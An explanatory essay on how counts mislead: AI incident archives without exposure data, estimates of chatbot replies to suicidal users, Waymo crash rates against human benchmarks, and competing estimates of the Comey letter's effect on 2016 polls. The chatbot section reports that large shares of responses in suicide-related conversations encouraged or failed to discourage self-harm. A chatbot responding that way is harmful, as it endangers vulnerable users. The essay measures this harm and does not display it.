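Suppose a million people use a program in its first year and one in a thousand comes to harm. If journalists and editors pick up a tenth of the 1,000 harms, an archive gains 100 incidents. In the second year the number of users doubles, the makers halve the rate of harm, and journalists, now more interested, pick up a fifth of the cases. There are 1,000 harms again, but the archive gains 200 incidents. Someone who saw only the archive would think that harm had doubled, although the number of people harmed was unchanged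 and each user's risk had halved. The count can also fall while harm grows, if journalists tire of a kind of story.

### Testing a count that rose by 55 percent

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says in its chapter on responsible AI that the AI Incident Database (AIID) lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The report accurately calls these incidents "documented", but it gives the figures right after warning that developers' safety testing is not keeping up with the technology. This placement may lead readers to conclude that AI did 55 percent more harm in 2025.

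Daniel Atherton, who edits the archive, told Time magazine that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. Editors' own work also affects the counts. In a roundup of the 148 records added between May and July 2026, Atherton (2026) explains that some came from older reporting and that systematic collecting can produce pronounced clusters, such as a group of incidents from Kosovo. The totals for past years therefore keep changing, according to a note to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The choice of archive affects the count even more. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper on incident monitoring, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218.

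Use also grew. According to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady between those dates, the average number of weekly users was about 2.6 times as high in 2025 as in 2024, and incidents per user fell by about 40 percent.

That figure is no more trustworthy as a measure of harm than the 55 percent rise, because ChatGPT's audience is the wrong denominator for much of the archive. MIT's tracker attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images, and the victim of a cloned voice may not use AI. The tracker also shows that the proportion of incidents caused by a system's lack of capability fell between 2021 and 2025, but the number of such incidents may still have risen because the total grew. The 362 records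 show that reporters and editors found at least that many alleged harms or near harms, but not whether AI became more or less dangerous to the people exposed to it.

### Asking a question that has a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues offer a method for separating the three quantities. An analyst starts with a "monitoring question" that has four parts, abbreviated SORT: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among these subjects, with this opportunity, how many of these events happen in each period?" For cloned voices in politics, an analyst might ask how many candidates for governor in close races are impersonated with a cloned voice in each election year. Answering that requires a list of close races as well as a list of fakes. The answer would still give only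 the number of impersonations, not the number of votes lost because of them.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two consecutive periods, using the best evidence available for each.

| Tier | Where the estimate comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Crash reports that the law requires |
| 2 | A combination of partial sources | Census data multiplied by survey data on scams |
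| 3 | A range supplied by experts | Used when no public figures support a rough estimate |
| 4 | No estimate | Experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

We can only be as confident in the result as we are in the weaker of the two estimates. The number of harms recorded in incident archives is a lower bound on the true number.

Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention, the fourth tier, as a finding, and three of their worked examples end without a classification. One concerns wrongful arrests after a faulty face match. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two such cases in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 face searches up to April 2023, but nobody totals the searches by state and local police, who do most of this work. Another concerns deepfake investment scams. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment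 fraud in 2025, up from 48,000 in 2024, and about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Harm from these scams is probably rising, but because failed attempts go unrecorded, the evidence can't show whether it is rising faster than attempts.

If both estimates are good enough, the directions of the two trends place the case in one of four groups.

| | Harm per unit of exposure rising | Harm per unit of exposure falling |
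|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

These labels show the direction of a change but not its size. Total harm can grow in a "mitigating" case if exposure rises faster than the rate of harm falls. Mengesha and colleagues also read that label as a sign that safeguards are working, but the two trends can't establish the cause. Harm per user can also fall because a product spreads from a few vulnerable enthusiasts to a broad public at lower risk.

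### Chatbots and self-harm

In their main case study, they estimate how many of the conversations in which Americans seek support about suicide or self-harm contain a chatbot response that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No public count of these conversations exists, so they built the estimate from partial sources.

They started with the estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then estimated the number of Americans using any chatbot each week from ChatGPT's user numbers, the American share of its users (about 18 percent) and ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic. This gave 34 million people in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They applied the 0.15 percent to each week's users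 to get the number of relevant conversations, and took OpenAI's test results as the rate of bad responses: about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
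| Undesired responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The case is "mitigating" because exposure rose and harm per conversation fell, even though the estimated number of undesired responses rose by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues gave this label a weight of 58.6 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent for "escalating".

The weights come from a simulation. The analysts judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values from those ranges and classified each draw. About 82 percent of the draws come out as mitigating and about 14 percent as escalating. A further step moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about the direction of a trend, which lowers the mitigating weight from about 82 percent to 58.6 percent. The final weight is therefore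 a cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer, and it depends on the analysts' judgement of the error factors.

### What the estimate can support

The calculation uses the same 0.15 percent share for both years, so the whole threefold rise in exposure comes from growth in users, and the whole fall in harm per conversation comes from OpenAI's test scores. If the true share were 0.05 or 0.5 percent in both years, the totals would change by a large factor but the label would stay the same, so the trend is less sensitive to this estimate than the totals are. But because the share is fixed, the study could not have detected a change in how often users talk about suicide.

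OpenAI chose the test cases behind those scores because they were likely to draw bad responses, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high, by an unknown amount. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The scores used in the case study imply that undesired responses became 87 percent less common between the older model, GPT-4o, and the October 2025 version of GPT-5, but clinicians who compared the two models' answers to difficult conversations about suicide found a reduction of 52 percent. If the clinicians were right and the August model was no better than GPT-4o, there would have been about 6 million undesired responses in 2025, and the rate per conversation would have fallen by about a fifth. The label would still be "mitigating", but by a much smaller margin.

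The estimate also applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, although OpenAI's share of use was shrinking and companion apps popular with teenagers may behave very differently. The 243 million weekly users would be about 72 percent of the US population, including infants, so the method probably double-counts people who use several chatbots. Yearly totals also hide changes within 2025. With the same inputs, estimated undesired responses peaked at around 600,000 in July and fell to roughly 130,000 in December. That is about the level of January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many users.

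The largest gap is between the event counted, an undesired response, and an injury. Such a response may leave a person no worse off, and a response that passes the test may still do damage over a long conversation. The calculation doesn't measure how many people hurt themselves or how many a good response helped. The case study supports the claim that ChatGPT's responses to difficult conversations probably improved while many more people had them, but it can't support any claim about the suicide rate.

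### A user's death and the base rate

In 2024, 48,824 people in the United States died by suicide, or 14.4 per 100,000, according to the CDC's *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury*. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports almost the same provisional total for 2025, 48,789.

If a chatbot has 100 million American users whose suicide risk matches the national average, taken as 14 per 100,000 a year, about 14,000 of them will die by suicide each year, or roughly 270 a week, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Many will have used it in their last days because they used it every week. Reporters who looked for such deaths could find several every day. A person's use of a chatbot before their death is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot contributed. What it said to them can be much stronger evidence, which is why the lawsuits over individual deaths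 depend on the transcripts.

The base rate also helps in interpreting OpenAI's figure that 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* estimates that 14.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2024 and that 4.6 million, more than one in a hundred, made a plan. Even if chatbots caused none of this, one might expect a weekly figure of roughly 0.15 percent.

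None of this shows that chatbots are harmless. If the imaginary chatbot raised its users' risk by 1 percent, 140 more people would die each year, a terrible toll for one product but an increase of only 0.3 percent in the national total. If suicides are independent events, chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 220 in either direction. Comparing one year with the next could reliably detect a rise only if it reached roughly 900 deaths, a 6 percent increase among the users, and nothing else changed.

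Other things also changed. *Suicide Deaths*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that suicides peaked at 49,476 in 2022 and suggests that the 988 crisis line, wider health benefits and distance from the pandemic may have contributed to the small decline since. Trends also differ by age. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, a CDC analysis, found that between 2021 and 2025 the share of emergency visits due to suspected attempts fell by 20.8 percent among 12- to 17-year-olds but rose by 1.4 to 15.2 percent among adults aged 26 and over, depending on the age group. Someone could therefore use these figures to blame chatbots or to clear them, depending on which ages they cited. The decline among teenagers does make a very large harmful effect in that group less plausible, since something else would have had to more than offset it, but it is easily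 compatible with a small one.

### Why users differ from non-users

Comparing chatbot users with non-users may not solve the problem of national trends, because the two groups probably had different suicide risks to begin with. In 2024 men's suicide rate was nearly four times women's, and people aged 80 and over had the highest rate of any age group. If users are younger than average, they will tend to have a lower suicide rate than non-users even if the chatbot is mildly harmful.

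Distress can bias the comparison the other way, because it may lead people to use a chatbot. In an invented population, one person in ten is severely depressed, with a suicide rate of 100 per 100,000, and the rate for everyone else is 5. The overall rate is then 14.5, close to the real one. If half of the depressed people and a quarter of the others use a chatbot for company, the rate is about 22 per 100,000 among users and 12 among non-users. Users die by suicide at nearly twice the rate of non-users, even though the chatbot has no effect on anyone's risk. This is the same confounding as with the doctor who gives one treatment to the sicker patients.

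Surveys confirm that many people use chatbots for this kind of support. Mengesha and colleagues cite three:

- Ueda and colleagues surveyed US adults in October 2025 and found that 35 percent of those aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly.
- Robb and Mann, in a survey from April and May 2025, found that 52 percent of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 12 percent used them specifically for emotional support.
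- Rock Health, in a December 2025 survey, found that 32 percent of US adults had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as a year earlier.

Each survey measures chatbot use at one time, so it helps estimate exposure but cannot show whether chatbots make people feel better or worse. Even if regular users reported more depression, the depression might have come first. Researchers can reduce this problem by following people over time and comparing users with non-users who had similar symptoms at the start. They can also randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not.

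Both designs need very large samples to study rare outcomes. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the suicide rate, a researcher would have to follow about 175,000 users and as many non-users for a year. Detecting a 1 percent rise would take more than a billion person-years in each group. Depression and loneliness are common enough to study with far fewer people, but inferring deaths from higher scores on a depression questionnaire requires another estimate.

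### Crashes per mile

Driverless taxis offer much better evidence, because US regulators collect crash reports and one operator, Waymo, publishes how far its cars drive, but raw counts are still misleading. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes of automated vehicles involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. They classified this case as mitigating, with a weight of 91 percent.

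Part of that fall may come from a change in the rules. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, explains the change in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies used to have to report trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, until an amendment that took effect in 2025 raised the threshold for property damage. The 2024 and 2025 counts therefore don't measure quite the same thing, even though their source is as authoritative as any in the field.

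Crash counts for driverless cars and human drivers aren't directly comparable, because companies report almost every bump, while around half of human crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. IIHS researchers read the companies' reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in 22 percent of 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and they had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

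The rate counts every crash a car was involved in, whoever caused it. The research paper behind the announcement, *Rise of the machines*, reports that the driverless vehicles were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor.

The 736 crashes also included vehicles from Cruise, Zoox and other companies. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for those companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that researchers and some members of Congress have long complained about this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types for automated and human-driven cars. This can show that a company's cars have relatively few collisions at intersections, for example, but not whether they crash more or less often overall.

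Waymo's own research is consistent with the IIHS study. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less frequent than the human benchmark (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent), and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent. Waymo's regularly updated website now covers 271.3 million miles to June 2026 and reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

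### Choosing the human benchmark

Much of the remaining argument concerns the human figure. Waymo's table of injury crashes per million miles shows how much depends on it.

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

Waymo's cars had similar crash rates in Phoenix and San Francisco, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90 percent below the local benchmark but would be 66 percent below the Phoenix one. There are good reasons for a higher benchmark. The researchers adjusted for Waymo's cars spending more time in some parts of a city than others, and they increased the human count to allow for unreported injury crashes. But both adjustments rely on estimates, and the correction for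 unreported crashes is a national average, which may not suit every city.

The average car on the road is older than a Waymo and lacks modern safety equipment, but this evidently explains little of the gap in injury claims between them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than the latest human-driven cars with driver-assistance systems.

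The choice of comparison drivers caused a louder dispute in July 2026. Researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers, who they said were far safer than ordinary motorists. They concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries was 1.5 times as high, as Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. The comparison used 16 crashes for the city's drivers and only three for Waymo, so the true Waymo rate could plausibly have been from about a third of the drivers' rate to more than four times as high. One of the three involved an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, according to Miller (2026) in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*. A speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped cars, killing a person in one of them, and that car bumped the Waymo. The crash belongs in a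 count of crashes involving Waymos, but it doesn't support the headline claim that Waymos "cause" more such crashes.

The researchers retracted the safety comparison within weeks, citing discrepancies in the city's data and in its definitions of serious crashes. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's early record encouraging but still argues that the benchmark should be professional drivers. The retraction doesn't affect that argument, because if a robotaxi replaces an Uber, the right comparison is the Uber driver's crash rate, not the average motorist's.

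Phil Koopman, a longtime researcher on self-driving safety, wants a stricter standard. As Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains, he would compare the car with a "careful and competent" human driver, who slows down near a school before any child runs into the road. This is a good test of whether a vehicle drove acceptably in a particular crash, but it doesn't show how many crashes robotaxis prevent, because most of the driving they replace isn't done by drivers that careful.

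Crash rates per mile also don't account for changes in the number of miles driven. Open Plans expects robotaxis to increase driving in New York, partly because they would travel empty when they couldn't find parking. If robotaxis had half the crash rate of the cabs they replaced but drove 20 percent more miles, crashes would fall by 40 percent instead of 50. For a passenger who would otherwise have taken the subway, the right comparison is the risk of a subway trip, which benchmarks based on human driving don't include.

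## Before and after: the Comey letter and the polls

Researchers can compare robotaxis with human drivers on the same streets, but a presidential campaign has no similar comparison group, because the whole country hears big news at about the same time. Instead, researchers usually compare voters after the news with voters a few days earlier, and try to estimate how much of any change would have happened without it.

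The best-known case concerns James Comey, then director of the FBI. On 28 October 2016, eleven days before the presidential election, he wrote to Congress that the bureau had found more emails that seemed relevant to its investigation of Hillary Clinton's private email server, which he had earlier described as complete. On 6 November he announced that the new emails called for no action against her, and two days later she lost. Analysts working largely from the same public polls have estimated that the letter reduced her lead by anywhere from zero to four points. Nobody disputes the letter's date or content, so the estimates differ almost entirely because analysts used different methods to estimate what her lead would have been without it.

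### How a before-and-after study works

In an interrupted time series, researchers measure the same outcome many times before and after an event. As Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández explain in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, the earlier measurements supply the trend to expect if the event had not happened, and a significant departure from that trend counts as an effect. Event studies in finance apply similar reasoning to share prices after company news. A simple version of the model is:

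outcome = level + trend × days + jump at the event + change in trend × days since the event + other events + noise

The level and the trend come from data collected before the event. Extending them past the event, and adding whatever other events would have done, gives the counterfactual. The jump is the immediate change, and the change in trend lets the effect grow or fade. Noise covers sampling error and differences between pollsters. The effect on any later day is therefore:

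effect = jump + change in trend × days since the event

For the Comey letter, the outcome is Clinton's lead, meaning her percentage minus Donald Trump's. If one voter in a hundred switches from her to him, the lead falls by two points.

### Interview dates and release dates

Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, argued in May 2017 that Clinton would probably have won without the letter. According to passages reproduced in Shannon's *The Comey Letter Probably Cost Clinton The Election* (2017), his site's projection had her 5.9 points ahead in the popular vote just after midnight on 28 October and 2.9 points ahead a week later. Her lead in the average swing state fell from 4.5 points to 1.7. Silver estimated the letter's effect at anywhere from about one point to three or four. He accepted that some of the fall may have been reversion to the mean, the tendency of an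 unusually good reading to be followed by an ordinary one.

The top of Silver's range depends on Clinton having led by nearly six points when the letter appeared, and on her keeping that lead without the letter. Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* disputed the starting figure in The Upshot's *A 2016 Review*. Pollsters often publish results days after the interviews, so an average that updates on publication can count old opinions as new movement. Cohn's own Florida poll, which had Trump four points ahead, finished the night before the letter but came out two days after it, so in a poll average it looked like part of the reaction.

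When the polls are sorted by interview date, Clinton's position before the letter looks weaker. She did not lead by six points in any of the 16 national surveys that began on or after 23 October and ended before the letter. The ABC News/*Washington Post* tracking poll had shown her 12 points ahead after the third debate, but only two ahead just before the letter. Cohn concluded that the letter might have had no discernible effect, but warned that the polls from those days were few and sometimes of poor quality. His Florida poll may have been one of the poor ones, since Trump won the state by about one point.

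A further problem is that a poll conducted over several days can include people interviewed before and after the event. Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who ran an election forecast, tried to date the change more precisely. In *The Comey effect* (Wang, 2016), he entered each poll's result on every day of its fieldwork and took the median for each day. His first chart showed Clinton's lead collapsing before the letter. The journalist Marcy Wheeler pointed this out on her blog, emptywheel (2016), and argued that the timing fitted better with the news that insurance premiums under the Affordable Care Act would rise sharply. Wang then shifted the time axis by three days. On the revised chart, the drop coincides with the letter, opinion swings four points towards Trump, and about half of the swing lasts.

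The biostatistician Rafael Irizarry also spread each poll over its fieldwork dates, giving less weight per day to longer polls, but did not shift the axis. In *Data on the Comey Effect* (Irizarry, 2017), he concluded that the letter had little or no effect and that the premium announcement, if anything, had a larger effect. Because the methods are otherwise similar, the three-day shift accounts for much of the disagreement.

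An invented example shows why the three-day shift is tempting but imperfect. Suppose that a new seven-day poll starts every day and that a candidate's lead falls by four points overnight. If an analyst enters each poll on all seven of its days and averages them, the lead on the chart has already fallen by 0.8 points three days before the event and by 1.7 points the day before it. The full drop appears only six days after the event. Wang was therefore right that an early drop on the chart doesn't rule out the letter as the cause. But this method spreads a sudden change over the days before and after it, so the middle of the fall should line up with the event. A three-day shift lines up a point closer to the start of the fall. Wang called the correction "a bit of a kludge" and suggested using only each poll's last interview date instead.

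### Where the slide began

Kennedy and colleagues, the committee of polling experts who reviewed the 2016 polls, examined the five national tracking polls from the last three weeks of the campaign. The polls showed different trends. In one, Clinton's support plunged in late October and then recovered, while in another it rose modestly and then tapered off. When the five were weighted equally, her average lead peaked at six points, fell to two and ended at two, which matches her margin in the popular vote. The decline began on 24 or 25 October, so the letter came around its midpoint. Because published figures lag behind the interviews, the committee thought the real decline might have begun on 22 or 23 October.

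The starting date of the trend matters a great deal. For example, in three readings close to the committee's average, the lead was six points on 22 October, four on 27 October and two on 31 October.

| Assumption about the days after 27 October | Expected lead on 31 October | Apparent effect of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| The lead would have returned to six points | 6 | −4 |
| The lead would have stayed at four points | 4 | −2 |
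| The slide of 0.4 points a day would have continued | 2.4 | −0.4 |

These assumptions are not absurd over four days, but a trend based on a few days becomes unreliable when extended for long. If the slide had continued, Clinton would have been 0.4 points behind by 7 November. She was actually about two points ahead, so the same reasoning would imply that the letter helped her.

The committee also ran a regression on all national polls conducted from 1 September to election day. After allowing for change over time and differences in polling methods, it found an immediate drop of about two points for Clinton following the letter. The drop did not last, as her support tended to rise again in the final days. Based on both analyses, Kennedy and colleagues described the evidence that the letter tipped the race as "mixed" at best.

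If the slide began before the letter, something else was already moving opinion, though the letter may have deepened or prolonged the slide. The premium rise, an average of 25 percent, is one candidate, but it became news on 24 or 25 October. If the slide began on the 22nd or 23rd, the premiums didn't start it. Cohn's explanation was that Clinton's boost from the third debate, on 19 October, was fading while reluctant Republicans returned to their party's nominee. Researchers who look only for rival headlines would miss this explanation because it involves no dramatic event.

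Trump's own late scandal shows that comparing polls before and after a date may be unable to separate the effects of several events. On 7 October the *Washington Post* published the *Access Hollywood* tape, a 2005 recording in which he bragged about groping women. The same day, WikiLeaks began releasing emails hacked from Clinton's campaign chairman, and the US government accused Russia of interfering in the election. The second debate followed two days later. Kennedy and colleagues thought the tape had noticeably affected the race, while several other analyses found no effect. Even a reliable finding of no change after 7 October would be hard to interpret, since the tape could have hurt Trump about as much as the emails hurt Clinton.

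### A small drop and a large one

In a September 2017 article in the Star Tribune, the political scientists Costas Panagopoulos and Aaron Weinschenk analysed a longer series of national polls, covering the 130 days from 1 July to the day before the election. Their model allowed for the economy, President Obama's approval rating, the party conventions, the debates and how much media coverage each candidate received. It showed a small drop in Clinton's lead after the letter, but the drop was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect over just the following three days. They found no effect of the *Access Hollywood* tape either.

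Panagopoulos and Weinschenk's controls probably make the letter look less important than it was. The letter dominated the news for about a week, and voters heard of it mainly through that coverage. A model that holds the amount of coverage constant may therefore remove part of the effect it is meant to measure. The two researchers acknowledged that they had not measured the tone of the coverage, that 130 observations make significant effects hard to find, and that national polls could not reveal small effects in the states that decided the election. They nevertheless saw no reason to think that the letter had caused shifts that were "sizable, persistent or consequential". Their evidence counts against a large and lasting shift, but it does not rule out a consequential one, because a very small shift would have been enough to change the winner. Wang retorted that an analyst can always cast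 doubt on an effect by choosing a method with large error bars. That is a fair warning, but small error bars are no better if they leave out the uncertainty about dates and trends.

Prediction markets avoid the dating problem because every trade has a recorded time. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011) review this approach in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*. Halcoussis, Lowenberg and Phillips (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Comey Effect on the 2016 Presidential Election*, used a market where people bet on who would win the popular vote. They found that the letter substantially reduced Clinton's estimated chance of winning it, while the debates and the tape had no significant effect.

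This shows that traders expected the letter to hurt her, but traders can misjudge voters. A small change in the expected vote can also cause a large change in the chance of winning. If traders expect a lead of four points, give or take three, the chance of winning is about 91 percent. If they then expect a lead of two points, the chance falls to about 75 percent. The market price can therefore fall substantially when voters move only modestly, or when they don't move at all and the traders are wrong.

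### Adding a comparison group

Some Americans had already voted when the letter appeared. Thirty-five states had opened early or postal voting to everyone before 28 October, while in the others, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Florida, most people voted after the news. In *Leveraging an October Surprise to Estimate Coattail Effects*, McCrary (2025) compared how county results in the two groups changed between the 2012 and 2016 elections. Trump's share rose by 3.2 percentage points more in the states where most people voted after the news, and Clinton's fell by two points more.

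The design assumes that the two groups of states would have moved in parallel without the letter, rather than making an assumption about the trend in national polls. In McCrary's tests of this assumption, the result disappears when the dividing line is moved to the date of the first debate, the *Access Hollywood* tape or the last debate, and the same groups of states show no such gap between 2008 and 2012. Comparing early and election-day votes in six states that report them separately gave effects of similar size.

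But the estimate is hard to accept at face value. The letter could also influence voters in the early-voting states unless they had already voted. If a fifth of voters there had done so, a gap of 3.2 points between the groups would mean that the letter raised Trump's share by about 16 points among everyone else. The polls show no shift close to that size. Some of the gap probably reflects another difference between the states that mattered in 2016 in particular, such as Trump's appeal in parts of the Midwest and Northeast. McCrary adjusted for the share of white residents without a college degree, but that may not capture all of the difference.

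Each estimate depends heavily on one assumption:

| Source | Estimated effect | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | Clinton's lead fell by 1 to 4 points | For the top of the range, she really led by nearly six points and would have kept that lead |
| Cohn | Possibly none | The few polls finished just before the letter were accurate |
| Wang | Lead fell by 4 points, about half of it lasting | A three-day shift puts the polls on the right dates |
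| Irizarry | Little or none | The polls need no such shift |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Lead fell by about 2 points, then recovered | The regression correctly allows for the slide that was already under way |
| Panagopoulos and Weinschenk | Small and not significant | Media coverage is a separate influence, not part of the letter's effect |
| Halcoussis and colleagues | Substantial fall in Clinton's chance of winning the popular vote | Traders judged the voters correctly |
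| McCrary | Trump's share rose by 3.2 points and Clinton's fell by 2 | States with and without early voting would have moved in parallel |

### How small an effect could have been decisive

Trump won Michigan by 0.2 percentage points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. Clinton would have become president if she had won all three and nothing else had changed. To have decided the election, the letter must therefore have reduced her margin in those states by at least 0.8 points on election day, which is equivalent to about four voters in a thousand switching from her to Trump.

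All of Silver's range is above that threshold, as are the two points that Wang considered lasting. The committee's estimate could fall on either side, depending on how fast the effect faded. If an initial drop of two points shrank by 0.1 points a day, 0.9 points remained after eleven days, and the letter was decisive. If it shrank by 0.15 points a day, less than 0.4 points remained, and without the letter Clinton would have won Michigan but still lost the election. The polls are far too noisy to distinguish these rates. These comparisons also assume that the letter had the same effect in the three states as it did nationally.

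Exit polls offer some state-level evidence. Kennedy and colleagues calculated that Clinton might have won Florida and Wisconsin if voters who decided in the last week had split evenly. That would have given her 271 electoral votes, one more than she needed. But this calculation doesn't show what would have happened without the letter. Late deciders might have favoured Trump anyway, because many were Republicans who disliked him and put off the decision, or because Clinton's campaign had neglected the Midwest.

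The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *The Evidence That the Comey Letter Threw the Election Is Overwhelming* argues that, because fewer than 100,000 votes decided the election, anyone who denies that the letter was decisive must believe that a week of dominant, damaging coverage had almost no effect. This makes a decisive effect plausible but not "nearly certain", because the effect could have faded to half a point by election day. Overall, the letter probably hurt Clinton, at least briefly, and may have cost her the presidency, but the evidence is too weak to establish whether it did.

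### When supporters stop answering

Most of these estimates depend on polls reaching the same mix of people before and after the letter. But bad news can embarrass or discourage a candidate's supporters, so that fewer of them agree to be polled. The candidate's lead then shrinks in the polls even if nobody has changed sides. Survey researchers call this differential non-response.

*The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, found that changes in who answered polls helped produce a large apparent swing in 2012. After Barack Obama's poor first debate against Mitt Romney, his nine-point lead in Pew Research Center polls became a tie. But the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 had also fallen, from 47 to 42 percent, and the share who remembered voting for his 2008 opponent had risen by five points. Either many people's memories of their vote had changed,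 or the second poll had reached more Republicans.

To find out which, the researchers surveyed a panel of people through their Xbox consoles. Over 83,000 of them had taken part before the debate and given their party and 2008 vote. After adjustment for age, sex, race, education and state, Obama's support in the panel fell six points in four days, much as it did in ordinary polls. When the researchers also adjusted for party, ideology and past vote, the drop shrank to two or three points. People had stated their party before the debate, so any later change of party could not distort the adjustment. Only 0.5 percent of the panel switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2 percent switched the other way.

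After Comey's letter, the polling company YouGov reinterviewed some of the people it had polled before and found that almost all still supported the same candidate. The few who had changed split about evenly. But Clinton's supporters had become 3 percent less likely than Trump's to respond, and after the *Access Hollywood* tape Trump's supporters had been 4 percent less likely than hers. In *Beware the phantom swings* (Rivers, 2016), YouGov's chief scientist called the resulting movements in the polls "phantom swings".

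A small difference in response rates can create most of an apparent Comey effect. If one side's supporters are 3 percent less likely to respond in an evenly divided electorate, an unadjusted poll will put their candidate about 1.5 points behind. The committee's regression estimated a two-point drop. Pollsters do adjust their samples, but the 2012 study shows that adjusting for demographics alone may not remove the problem.

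YouGov's re-interviews don't settle whether the letter hurt Clinton. The company published them on 1 November, so they cover only the first few days after the letter. It also expected Clinton to win by roughly Obama's 2012 margin of nearly four points, but she won the popular vote by two. Silver cited a different panel, run by the political scientist Dan Hopkins and others, in which the same people moved about four points against Clinton between mid-October and the end of the campaign. Re-interviewing the same people prevents most phantom swings, but anything that happened during those weeks could have caused the shift in that panel.

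Many of the voters who moved toward Trump may never have supported Clinton. Kennedy and colleagues examined a study in which Pew interviewed 1,254 voters before and after the election. Only 0.4 percent switched from Clinton to Trump, and 0.3 percent switched the other way. Most of Trump's gains came from people who had earlier named a minor candidate or none.

People who refuse to answer a poll may also be less likely to vote, in which case part of a phantom swing would be real. Gelman and colleagues considered this speculative, and noted that Democrats' reluctance to answer polls in 2012 was short-lived. There is a hint of the effect in 2016, though. McCrary found that registered Democrats' share of the early ballots in North Carolina fell by 2.3 percentage points after the letter, compared with the pattern in 2012, and did not recover.

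### Comparing people interviewed just before and just after

When an event happens partway through a survey, researchers can compare people who answered before it with people who answered after it, with the same questions and methods for both groups. Muñoz and colleagues call this the "unexpected event during surveys" design. Their example is the January 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, which took place during fieldwork for the European Social Survey.

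The comparison is valid under two main assumptions. The event must be the only reason why answers changed between the two periods, and the timing of people's interviews must have nothing to do with their opinions. Muñoz and colleagues describe several ways in which these assumptions fail:

- Another event may happen at the same time, as on 7 October 2016.
- Opinion may already have been moving, in which case almost any dividing date will seem to mark an effect.
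- Somebody may have chosen the date for political reasons. A partisan newspaper that holds a corruption story until it will do most damage makes the timing part of the problem.
- People who are hard to reach give their interviews later. In 18 of the 21 countries in one round of the European Social Survey, respondents who needed more contact attempts were interviewed significantly later in the fieldwork.
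- The event itself may change who agrees to answer.

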